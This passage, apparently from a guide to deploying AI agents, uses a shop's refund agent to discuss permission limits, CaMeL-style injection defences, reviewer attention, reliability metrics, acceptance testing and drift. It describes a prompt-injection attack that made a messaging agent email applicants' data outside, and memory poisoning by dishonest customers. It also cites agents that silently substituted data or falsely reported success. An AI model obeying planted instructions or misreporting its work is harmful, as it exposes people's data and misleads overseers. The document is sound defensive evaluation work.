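Sohail and Haider switched off the permission filter, the field checks and the approval step together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered. People stepped in during eight of the scenarios with limits and none of those without, which may account for some of the improvement. All the multi-step jobs failed without the approval step, which the researchers attribute to the model sending its actions in rapid succession. Software that waited for a new client to exist before creating the invoice might have solved this without a person. Sohail and Haider also tested their own system,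 and their claim that it is 13.5 times as fast as manual work relies on industry benchmarks, not on people they timed.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

A typed contract checks the model's request after the model has read everything, including any instruction a dishonest customer has planted. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, keeps planted text away from the model that decides what to do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *CaMeLoT*. One model reads the trusted request and writes a short program that sets out the tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and returns particular values, such as a date or a name. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks every tool call against the firm's rules.

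In the shop, the trusted request would be to process a claim under the returns policy, and the customer's message would be untrusted data. The program might look up the order, have the second model report whether the customer says the goods are damaged, and then either pay or pass the case to staff. A customer who asks for another customer's address can't add a step to this program. A customer who falsely claims damage can still be paid, because untrusted data can determine which existing steps the program takes.

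*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured how this protection affects performance on 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates work to four specialised agents. Applying CaMeL to each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average reduction was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which implies about 27 points for the other three. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on CaMeL, so the study isn't fully independent, although its results are unfavourable to CaMeL.

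Most of the losses occurred because the first model has to write its program before it sees any data. An ordinary agent can add a step if the data make one necessary, but a CaMeL agent can take only the steps already in its program. In several runs, a specialised agent had no data for the requested dates or machine and returned data for something similar, and the program continued without detecting the substitution. Sohail and Haider's limits could raise completion while CaMeL lowers it because their agent could still change its approach after an error message.

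Peters-Gill and colleagues measured CaMeL's security benefit on a separate set of office, banking and travel tasks, with instructions planted in the material that the agents read. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Most of this gain came from two older models. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. A firm using GPT-5.5 would therefore have completed fewer tasks with CaMeL, with no measured gain in security. GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable, because these attacks were not adapted to the model under test. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large competition in which attackers who adapted their attacks had some success against every frontier model.

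Every attack that got past CaMeL did so when one agent passed text to another. In a demonstration, the researchers planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The coordinating agent treated the database text as untrusted, but included a summary of it in its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. To fix this, the researchers sent instructions and data through separate channels and used software to keep data out of the instructions. After that, none of the 949 attempts on each model succeeded, but the share of maintenance tasks completed fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

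Other groups report less favourable results, although they don't all test the same design. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and Progent, the least-privilege system mentioned earlier, to agents that can type commands into a terminal. Neither adaptation measurably reduced successful attacks. The Progent adaptation lowered the task completion rate by 64 to 75% on three of the four models where this was measured, and the CaMeL adaptation lowered it by less. These results cover only *INFUSE*'s own adaptations, and terminal commands are hard for any monitor to judge.

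In *Twin Agent* (2026), CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 30.9% of tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. CaMeL's inventors had reported roughly 35%. *Twin Agent* attributes the drop to its having reduced CaMeL's permitted attempts from ten to three to save computing power. Its result is therefore better evidence that CaMeL needs retries than of how much CaMeL reduces task completion. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended tasks in changing conditions, found that every GPT-4o-based defence it tested completed far fewer tasks than an undefended agent.

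The refund agent's work is more predictable than this. Claims nearly always need the same few steps, so a program written in advance could handle most claims and send the rest to staff. The shop could also check the program before running it. CaMeL's rules apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily require that something eventually happens. Nikolaou and colleagues instead convert the whole program into a simplified model and examine every path through it. With such a check, the shop could reject any program that might end without replying to the customer or passing the claim to staff. The simplified model includes some paths the real program would never take, so the check may also reject sound programs.

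### Whether people notice mistakes

Firms often leave decisions to a person when they depend on judgement that nobody can write into a rule. This adds protection only if the person notices when the system is wrong. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it worked faster and produced better results. The researchers also designed a task on which GPT-4 would tend to give a convincing but wrong answer. About 84% of consultants without GPT-4 solved it, compared with 60 to 70% of those who had it. A short training session on using the model did not help.

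GPT-4 is now obsolete, and the consultants were writing recommendations, not approving an agent's actions. But they were skilled and working in their own field, and many still missed the model's errors. Like a clerk reviewing refunds, they had no warning that the model would get the task wrong.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. On average, the people and the system together did worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to do better than either alone when the people were more skilled at the task than the system, and worse than the system alone when the system was more skilled. A shop should therefore check how accurately its staff decide claims on their own before it counts their approval as a safeguard.

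More recently, five human annotators helped to check ScopeBench's reviewing model by reading the records of 100 runs and marking every action they thought had crossed the boundary. All five agreed in only 68 of the runs on whether the agent had broken its limit. The annotators read complete records, whereas a clerk with a one-line summary and an "approve" button has much less information.

People do better when the software asks them something they already know. In one of Sohail and Haider's scenarios, a user asks the agent to update John's phone number, but three clients are called John. Without the limits, the agent chose the wrong John and reported success. With them, it listed all three and the user picked the right one. The approval step for multi-step work was a weaker test of human judgement, because Sohail and Haider counted how often the software held a plan for approval, not how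 often the person approving it would have caught a bad one.

When nearly every request is sound, staff can easily start approving requests without reading them. Suppose a clerk reviews 100 refund requests a day, of which one should be refused. A clerk who approves them all unread is right 99% of the time, and the approval log differs from a perfect reviewer's by one entry a day. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that the demands on human oversight can outgrow people's ability to intervene.

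A firm can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting mistakes. If the shop slips 20 wrong refunds into a clerk's queue over a few weeks and she rejects 18, the method used earlier for failure rates gives a 95% lower limit of about 72% on her rate of catching such errors. If 1% of refunds are wrong, her review would then reduce that to between 0.1% and 0.3%. If she rejects only two of the 20, the approval step delays customers and catches few errors.

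The shop can improve these odds by asking for approval less often and showing the clerk more evidence. She could see the delivery record and the customer's photograph next to the proposed refund, so that she doesn't have to rely on the agent's own summary. A language model could also read the records of completed cases and pick out those that need a person's attention, although this would be too late to stop a payment. Reviews by Sonnet 5 in ScopeBench cost an average of $0.23 each, and the expert's sample contained no violation that it had missed.

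## What repeated tests on work tasks show

A clerk who reviews the agent's refund decisions needs to know how often they are wrong. Running the agent once through a set of past claims measures its accuracy, but doesn't show whether it would decide the same claims the same way again. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this by repeatedly giving the same tasks to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

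The tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA consists of questions that a general assistant has to answer by searching the web, running code or reading files. The researchers used 165 of them. τ-bench includes a simulated airline service desk, where the agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings, and changes or refunds them under a written policy. This is close to the work of the shop's refund agent. The researchers used only the 26 airline tasks in which an earlier check had found no errors.

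Every model attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions to imitate real users' typing mistakes and abbreviations, made tools fail at random, and changed the format of the data (for example, "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00"). They also asked each agent, after finishing a task, to rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100.

### Four parts of reliability

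Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. *Consistency* is whether the agent gets the same result when nothing has changed. If *p* is the share of runs in which it completes a task, the variance of the results is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 1/4, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)². The consistency score is the average of this value over all tasks.

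| Successes in five runs | *p* | (2*p* − 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.04 |

A task that the agent completes in four runs out of five therefore scores 0.36, and so does one that it completes only once. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of their runs. The first completes the same four-fifths of the tasks every time and always fails the rest, so its consistency is 1. The second completes each task in four runs out of five, so its consistency is 0.36. The shop could find out which kinds of claim the first agent always gets wrong and send them to staff, but it could not do this with the second, which might get any claim wrong.

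Measuring consistency over five runs makes an erratic agent look slightly more consistent than it is. If an agent succeeds on a task exactly half the time, its true consistency is 0, but its score averages 0.2 over many sets of five runs because most sets are uneven by chance. The researchers also measured whether the agent took the same actions in the same order, and whether each run used similar amounts of time and money.

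*Robustness* is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. *Predictability* is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. For each task, the researchers squared the difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. At 90% confidence, an agent loses 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails.

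*Safety* here covers only how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the violations are. GPT-4o, an older language model, searched the records for violations such as refunding the wrong amount or opening an account without checking the customer's identity. Each task with a violation received a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on its most serious violation. If an agent breaks a rule in 10% of tasks and those tasks have an average weight of 0.5, its risk is 0.05 and its safety score is 0.95. The overall reliability score leaves safety out because an average could hide catastrophic harm by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

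### What two years of new models changed

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved much less, rising moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA.

Part of this difference comes from how the score is calculated. Most models were already close to the maximum on two measures, coping with failing tools and coping with altered formats, so two-ninths of the overall score had little room to rise. Consistency can also fall as an agent improves. An agent with a 10% chance of completing each task has a consistency of 0.64, while one with a 50% chance has a consistency of 0. Developers may therefore have made more progress than the flat trend suggests. The results for each part of reliability are more useful to a business than the overall score.

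Consistency remained low in every model. Agents that could complete a task often failed it on another run. They usually chose the same kinds of action each time but carried them out in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a task.

The high scores for coping with failing tools may be partly because the test was mild. The published pseudocode triggers a fault on 20% of tool calls, then automatically retries each failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). If the experiment followed the pseudocode, the agents saw an error on only about 2% of their calls.

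Rewording the instructions caused more trouble. Several models did much worse on GAIA, though most of the leading models changed little on the airline tasks. The researchers suggest that an airline agent has few actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does less damage. On an open-ended task, the same misreading can lead to a different web search and then to further mistakes.

The newer models, especially Anthropic's, were better *calibrated*, meaning their average confidence was closer to their success rate. But calibration alone doesn't help the shop decide which claims to send to staff. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every claim and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but the shop can't use its confidence to tell which claims are wrong. On the airline tasks, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures. Only Claude Opus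 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The shop would therefore be unwise to defer claims based on the agent's own confidence without first testing that score on past claims.

The clearest improvement was in safety. The newest leading models broke far fewer rules on the airline tasks, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation in all the models, which is a good reason for the shop to have ordinary software calculate each refund.

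Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, that they tried only one set-up for each, and that the model judging safety can make mistakes. They also set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero wherever a model allowed it. Businesses often use a higher setting, so their agents may be less consistent. The airline results also rest on only 26 tasks. By the calculation used earlier for clean test runs, an agent that completed all of them could still fail on up to 11% of similar tasks.

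The researchers argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from capability, because two equally accurate agents can differ greatly in how predictable their failures are. Some people object that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable, but this is true only of a model that never fails.

### One success or eight in a row

Researchers often report pass@*k*, which measures whether an agent succeeds at least once in *k* tries. A stricter measure, pass^*k*, counts a task as solved only if all *k* tries succeed. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, pass@*k* equals 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^*k* equals *p*^*k*. With eight tries, the same agent can score very differently on the two measures.

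| Success rate on one try | At least one success in eight | Eight successes in eight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 17% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 92% |

To have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, an agent needs a success rate of 98.7% on each try.

These figures change if the tries are not independent. An agent might always complete nine tasks out of ten and never complete the tenth. Its average success rate and both measures for eight tries would then be 90%. A large gap between the two measures therefore indicates that an agent succeeds at the same task on some runs and fails on others, which the average alone doesn't show.

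Whether an agent succeeds at least once in several attempts is a reasonable measure of what it is able to do. This measure also suits work such as programming, where automatic tests can pick out the attempt that works. The shop has no such test for refunds, since a test that could check every decision would make the agent unnecessary. Its customers receive the agent's first answer. If the agent handles a certain kind of valid claim correctly 90% of the time, the chance that eight customers with such claims will all get their money is only 43%.

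But a dishonest customer can keep trying. If the agent pays a certain false claim 10% of the time, someone who submits it eight times under different names has a 57% chance of being paid at least once. For honest claims, the shop needs the agent to succeed every time, but for fraud it needs to know how often an attacker succeeds at least once over repeated attempts.

### Scores on professional work

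Several benchmarks use tasks closer to office work than GAIA's questions. OpenAI built GDPval from the work of experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including compliance officer and estate agent. Experts in the field compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI launched the benchmark in September 2025, the experts rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). That model was Claude Opus 4.1. In OpenAI's updated results, the top model's figure was about 74%.

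These percentages count ties as wins for the model, so a model as good as the professionals would score above 50%. For example, if the experts called 10% of the comparisons a tie and split the rest evenly, the model would score 55%. The percentages also don't show how bad the model's worst work is, because a weak slide and an invoice made out to the wrong client each count as one loss.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs its own version of GDPval and other tests of office work.

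| Test | What it measures | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, at launch | work products in 44 occupations, compared with a professional's | OpenAI | Claude Opus 4.1: as good or better in 47.6% of comparisons |
| GDPval-AA v2.1 | tasks adapted from GDPval | Artificial Analysis | Claude Opus 5.5: 1866 Elo points |
| AutomationBench-AA | business workflows, based on a benchmark by the software company Zapier | Artificial Analysis | GPT-6 Astra: 69% |
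| GDP.pdf | reasoning about professional documents | Artificial Analysis | GPT-6 Astra: met every criterion in 31% of attempts |

*Elo* points, which come from chess, rank competitors by their results against one another. Under the usual formula, a model that leads another by *d* points should win 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their comparisons. Claude Opus 5.5 led the third-placed model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by 10 points, so it should win about 51% of the time. A firm choosing between the two could reasonably ignore that difference and compare their prices. An Elo score measures only how a model's work compares with that of other models, not whether the work was good enough to send to a client.

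A newer model can be worse than an older one at a particular kind of work. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on workflows and documents, but about 45 points lower on a previous version of GDPval-AA. That gap implies Astra would win about 44% of comparisons with Sol. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have stopped too early, though the comparison doesn't prove this.

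A higher score can also come partly from more computing. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026), that model would win over 85% of comparisons with its predecessor, but it used 280 million tokens on the test, while its predecessor used 58 million. A deployer that limits spending per task may not see the full improvement.

The 31% on GDP.pdf shows how much a strict marking rule matters. If each task had ten criteria and a model met each one 89% of the time, independently, it would meet all ten in only 31% of attempts. A firm that needs every figure in a report to be right should look at this kind of score. A firm that has an editor correct the report may care more about how many criteria the model usually meets.

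### Faulty answer keys and familiar questions

Errors in a benchmark can make its scores wrong for every model. The reliability study used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and others had found mistakes in the other 24, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. If those mistakes made a perfect agent fail all 24 tasks, it would score only 52% on the original set.

Rabanser and colleagues compared the two versions. All the agents were markedly more accurate on the corrected set. Their confidence also usually matched their results better, because an agent that is confident in a right answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, which makes sense because an agent that gives the same right answer five times fails all five times against a wrong key, and the formula counts this as perfect consistency.

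Models may also do well because they have seen the questions before. When OpenAI tested Astra's ability to exploit software flaws, it added two new benchmarks because exposure to past vulnerabilities might have affected the results on existing ones. An agent with web access can also look up answers during a test. Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate new versions of a task, with different field names or tool faults, so that a memorised answer is less useful. The shop can similarly change the dates and amounts in a past claim and work out the right decision again.

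A benchmark may measure something other than what its name suggests, even when its answers are correct and its questions are unfamiliar to the model. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) examined what the questions in 20 benchmarks require. They wrote 18 scales, including logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of social science, and had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions on each scale from 0 (not needed) to 5 or above. Five people also rated a sample of the questions and then agreed on common ratings, and GPT-4o's ratings were close to these.

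None of the benchmarks measured everything it claimed to and nothing else. For example, a set of civil service examination questions is meant to test logical reasoning, but the questions varied more in how much knowledge of applied and social science they required than in how much reasoning. A firm that chose a model by this score might get one that knows more facts but reasons no better.

The same ratings explain why one model can get very different scores on tests that are all meant to measure reasoning. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion weights scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 13.3% on the harder questions in OlymMATH, a set of mathematics olympiad problems. A typical GSM8K question rates about 2 on the scale for quantitative reasoning, while the hard OlymMATH questions rate around 4 or 5 on some scales. A buyer who saw only the GSM8K score would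 have greatly overestimated the model's ability to solve harder problems.

### Predicting success on a new task

If a firm knows what a task requires and how well a model meets each requirement, it should be able to predict whether the model will succeed before running it. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 15 language models. They estimated each model's ability as roughly the difficulty level at which it answers half the questions correctly. A model with an ability of 4 gets about half the questions at level 4 wrong, so that score doesn't mean it can be trusted with them.

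To make their predictions, they trained a separate small model on each question's ratings and on whether the language model had answered it correctly. They measured the predictor's accuracy with *AUROC*, the probability that it gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the language model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

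| Questions to predict | AUROC, using rated demands | AUROC, using a fine-tuned Llama model | Average error in predicted success rates, using rated demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 2 percentage points |
| from new benchmarks | 0.75 | much lower than on familiar tasks | 4 percentage points |

On a new benchmark, the predictor ranks a success above a failure three times out of four. That is accurate enough to help choose which model to try on a task, but not to let a system act unsupervised. A model's average benchmark score would be no better than guessing at this ranking, because it gives every question the same chance of success.

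*ADeLe*, a research summary on Microsoft's website, gives the method's accuracy on new tasks as about 88%. This figure seems to be the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar kinds of task, which does not mean that 88% of the predictions were correct. A buyer should expect less accurate predictions on unfamiliar work.

The method takes little computing time once the ratings exist. In the preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) report that training the predictor for one language model took four seconds on an ordinary processor, whereas fine-tuning the Llama model took 300 hours on a graphics processor. They attribute the weaker results on new benchmarks mainly to gaps in their data, which covered only 63 tasks and contained few very difficult questions. Predictions for reasoning models worsened most. All 15 models are old, and the questions did not involve tools or long conversations,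 so the same accuracy may not hold for the refund agent.

The shop could still use the idea by rating past claims for features that make them difficult, such as the number of items or a contradiction between the customer's message and the delivery record, and checking which features predict mistakes. Those features might separate good decisions from bad ones better than the agent's own confidence does. Ratings can also help in choosing test cases. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to select smaller sets of questions for evaluating models.

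### An acceptance test for the refund agent

Suppose the American shop wants its agent to pay refunds of up to $200 without a person's approval. To establish the correct answers, two employees should separately decide each test claim under the returns policy. If they disagree and the policy doesn't settle it, the correct answer is for the agent to pass the claim to staff. The test should include such claims, because without them it would be easier than the job.

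The agent should then handle the claims in a copy of the shop's systems, with a dummy payment provider. τ-bench marks a task by comparing the final state of its database with the correct one, and the shop can do the same for payments. The shop also has to read the agent's messages and the record of its actions, because the database would look correct even if the agent had told one customer another's address.

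#### Severity

The shop has to decide beforehand how serious each kind of mistake is. It might use the weights from the reliability study:

| Weight | Examples |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | an unclear reply, or passing an easy claim to staff |
| 0.5 | a small error in the amount of a refund |
| 1 | paying a claim that doesn't qualify, refusing one that does, disclosing personal data, or reporting a payment that never happened |

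A weighted total helps the shop compare two versions of the agent, but it is a poor pass mark because forty unclear replies and ten disclosures of personal data both add up to 10. The mistakes in the last row of the table, which the shop can call serious mistakes, therefore need their own limit.

#### Cases

Most of the claims should be a random sample of recent ones, with separate groups for the claims that the shop worries about most.

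In *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering*, Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) recommend this kind of grouping, with a failure rate for each expected behaviour. They trained 100 copies of a language model to judge whether reviews of household products were favourable. The copies were about equally accurate on those reviews, but their accuracy differed on reviews of ten other types of product. They then scored the copies on eight groups of reviews, such as those containing comparisons or negatives. These scores improved predictions of the copies' accuracy on five of the ten other types, while scores on randomly chosen groups did not improve them similarly. Some groups were too broad to be informative, such as one definition of "negatives" that covered half of all the reviews. A group such as "expensive claims where the parcel arrived late" is probably more useful to the shop than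 "expensive claims".

#### Pass marks

To show that the agent makes serious mistakes on fewer than 1% of claims, the shop can use either of two tests from the earlier table. One has 299 cases and allows no serious mistakes, and the other has 773 cases and allows up to three. The larger test is less likely to reject a good agent. An agent that makes serious mistakes on 0.2% of claims has a 55% chance of passing the smaller test and a 93% chance of passing the larger one. The extra cases are worth the effort if the shop would lose weeks of work by rejecting a good agent.

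A complete test might look like this:

| Part of the test | Cases | Pass mark | What a pass shows, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| random sample of recent claims | 773 | at most 3 serious mistakes | serious mistakes on under 1% of claims |
| claims for more than $100 | 150 | no serious mistakes | serious mistakes on under 2% of these claims |
| same claim, five runs | 200 | at most 4 claims with differing decisions | decisions differ over five runs on under 5% of claims |
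| same claim, reworded | 200 | at most 4 changed decisions | rewording goes with a changed decision on under 5% of claims |
| claims with a tool failure | 59 | no double payments or false reports of payment | such mistakes on under 5% of similar cases |

The repeated, reworded and tool-failure cases can reuse claims from the random sample. The whole test then needs about 2,000 runs, but the two staff members each have to work out only 923 correct answers. At two minutes an answer, that takes each of them 31 hours.

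For the random sample, only the agent's first run on each claim should count towards the pass mark. Otherwise, the shop might be tempted to count the best run. Five runs will not reveal every unstable decision. If the agent decides a claim wrongly 10% of the time, there is only a 41% chance that its five decisions won't all match. More runs on each claim would catch more of these cases and take little staff time.

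The shop should count changed decisions instead of comparing accuracy before and after rewording. If rewording makes ten right decisions wrong and ten wrong decisions right, the accuracy stays the same, but 20 customers get a different answer. Some decisions would have changed without any rewording, so the shop should compare this count with the number that change when it repeats the run with the same wording.

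The tool failures should include a payment that succeeds but whose confirmation never arrives. An agent that receives only an error may pay again. In the pseudocode from the reliability study, a call that ends in an error never reaches the tool, so that experiment would not have revealed this mistake. The payment software's running total for each order should block the second payment, and the test would also check this.

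Messages with planted instructions need a different kind of test, because attackers don't choose their wording at random. The shop can give a skilled tester a fixed number of days to make the agent break a rule, and treat any serious violation as a reason to delay the release.

The agent must pass all five parts of the test. This protects the shop, because a high score in one part can't make up for a failure in another, but it makes passing harder. If the results were independent, an agent with a 90% chance of passing each part would pass all five only 59% of the time. The shop can improve a good agent's chances without lowering its standards by using more cases, as in the larger random sample.

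The standards should depend on how the agent's decisions are used. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision. If the agent only drafts decisions for a clerk, the shop could accept more mistakes, provided it has tested how many the clerk catches.

If the agent fails, the shop can study the mistakes and reword the agent's instructions, but it then needs new claims for the next acceptance test. The corrected agent may do well on the old claims only because the shop changed the instructions to suit them. The shop can still use the old claims to check quickly that a later change hasn't brought back a corrected mistake.

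## What happens after release: changes, monitoring and failures

An acceptance test measures one version of the agent on claims from one period. After release, the claims may change, and so may the model, the software that runs it, the shop's prompts and tools, and whatever the agent stores from earlier work. Any of these changes can make the test result a poor guide to the agent's current performance.

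### New cases and new right answers

*Drift* is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in the correct answers to them, that alters its performance. If the shop starts selling furniture, its agent will receive claims about scratched table legs, which the test sample didn't include. If the shop extends its returns period from 30 days to 60, customers will send much the same messages, but the correct answer to many of them will change.

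The shop can detect new types of claim by counting how many claims concern each type of product, how many are for more than $100, and how many the agent passes to staff. It doesn't need to know any right answers to do this. But these counts may stay the same when the right answers change, so somebody also has to check the agent's decisions. A clerk can check a refund decision in a couple of minutes, whereas a firm that predicts what a house will sell for has to wait until the house is sold to check its prediction.

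### A different model under the same name

When a firm rents a model, the provider may replace it with a new version without being asked. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. They gave each version 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and told it to work out step by step whether each was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

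This is weak evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at arithmetic. The June version did not follow the instruction to reason and replied with little more than a yes or no. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the fall came from how the model responded to the prompt. The June version also classified nearly 99% of the numbers as composite (not prime), so it got almost every composite number right and almost every prime wrong. A test containing only composite numbers would have missed this fault.

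*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and others tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same model name in OpenAI's interface. In long conversations, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test. Both models are long obsolete, but a provider can still update a model without changing its name.

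### Three changes to Claude Code

The behaviour of a rented system can also change while the model's weights stay the same. In early 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that its work had worsened. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

| Introduced | Change | Effect | Reversed or fixed |
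|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | less reasoning by default, to shorten delays | users found the agent less intelligent | April 7 |
| March 26 | deletion of old reasoning when a user returned after an hour; a bug repeated the deletion at every later turn | the agent became forgetful and repetitive | April 10 |
| April 16 | an instruction to keep replies short | worse programming | April 20 |

Anthropic had tested all three changes. Its tests of the first showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays, and the company misjudged whether its users would prefer intelligence or speed. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, so the engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

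Several weeks of testing had shown no sign of harm from the instruction to write less. After the complaints, Anthropic ran broader evaluations, one of which showed a drop of 3%. Drops of this size are easy to miss. If an agent's success rate falls from 90% to 87%, a firm needs to test each version on about 1,800 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. Running both versions on the same cases generally reduces that number.

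This is Anthropic's own account, and its customers can do little to check the causes it gives. Anthropic says the changes didn't affect firms that use its models directly through the programming interface. Those firms set the reasoning effort and write the system prompt themselves, so they have more control, but they also have to test their own edits. A shop that adds one line to its agent's prompt, or renames a field in its order database, may cause the same kind of fault.

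### What a system learns in use

Some systems change because of their own decisions. A firm may retrain its model every month on recent cases, and the records of those cases may repeat the model's mistakes. If the refund agent wrongly refused many claims for late parcels and few customers appealed, the shop would record those refusals as correct. A lender has a related problem, because it never finds out whether the applicants its model rejected would have repaid.

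An agent with a stored memory can change its behaviour without retraining. Suppose a clerk excuses one customer from photographing a broken mug, and the agent saves the note "broken mugs don't need a photograph". It may then apply the exception to every broken mug, even though its weights, prompt and tools haven't changed since the shop tested it. A dishonest customer could also try to get a false rule into the memory, where it would affect other people's later claims.

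The shop can prevent this by having a staff member approve each note the agent proposes before the agent can use it. An approved note counts as an edit to the prompt, and the shop tests it the same way. Details of a single claim, such as an order number, don't need this review if the software deletes them when the claim closes. A retrained model should have to pass the acceptance test before it replaces the old one.

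### Introducing a change

Many developers offer dated versions of their models. A shop that specifies a dated version in its software can decide when to switch, until the developer retires that version. The developer can still change its filters or hidden instructions, so the shop should also run the same few hundred old claims through the agent every night. If the decisions on those claims change, something in the system has probably changed. If they stay the same while mistakes on new claims increase, the new claims are more likely to be the cause.

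Some decisions will differ from night to night by chance. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Chen and colleagues asked the same version the same questions again, and its answers changed at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. At the lower rate, rerunning 500 old claims would change 14 decisions with no change to the system. The shop therefore has to measure how often its agent's decisions normally change before it can recognise an abnormal rate.

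Before the shop adopts a new version, it can run it alongside the old one. Both versions receive the same claims, but only the old one can pay refunds or write to customers. Suppose they agree on 960 of 1,000 claims. Staff then need to examine only the other 40 to learn which version is better. If the new version is right in 28 of these and the old one in 12, the new one is probably better, because two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time. This comparison can't reveal mistakes that both versions make, or how customers would respond to the new version's messages.

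A trial like this is also a low-risk way to find out that a new safeguard doesn't work. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a checker that judged whether to accept agents' claims to have finished a task. It ran without the power to block anything. Of the 518 cases it would have blocked, only two should have been blocked, so its verdicts remained advisory.

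After such a trial, the shop can release the new version gradually. Suppose the shop has grown and now receives 5,000 claims a week. It might give the new version a random 5% of them and raise the share in steps. If the new version makes serious mistakes on 4% of claims, it will make about ten in the first week instead of 200. But if only 3% of claims are for more than $100, it will handle only seven or eight of those that week, so the shop may have to run the small share for longer. Anthropic now plans gradual releases for any change that might make its agent less intelligent, with a waiting period before the change reaches everyone.

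*Rollback* means returning to the previous version when the new one fails. The shop should save the model version, prompt, tools, approved notes and payment rules together, because restoring only the prompt may create a combination that nobody has tested. Rollback also can't recall a payment or a message, which is one reason to keep the enforced caps while a new version is still unproven. The shop should also rehearse the procedure. Nguyen and Tran document a rollback policy in detail, but their records contain no real rollback, so they don't claim that it works.

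In regulated fields, a planned change may also need approval, but the shop has good reason to follow these steps even where no law requires them.

### Reviewing 400 claims a week

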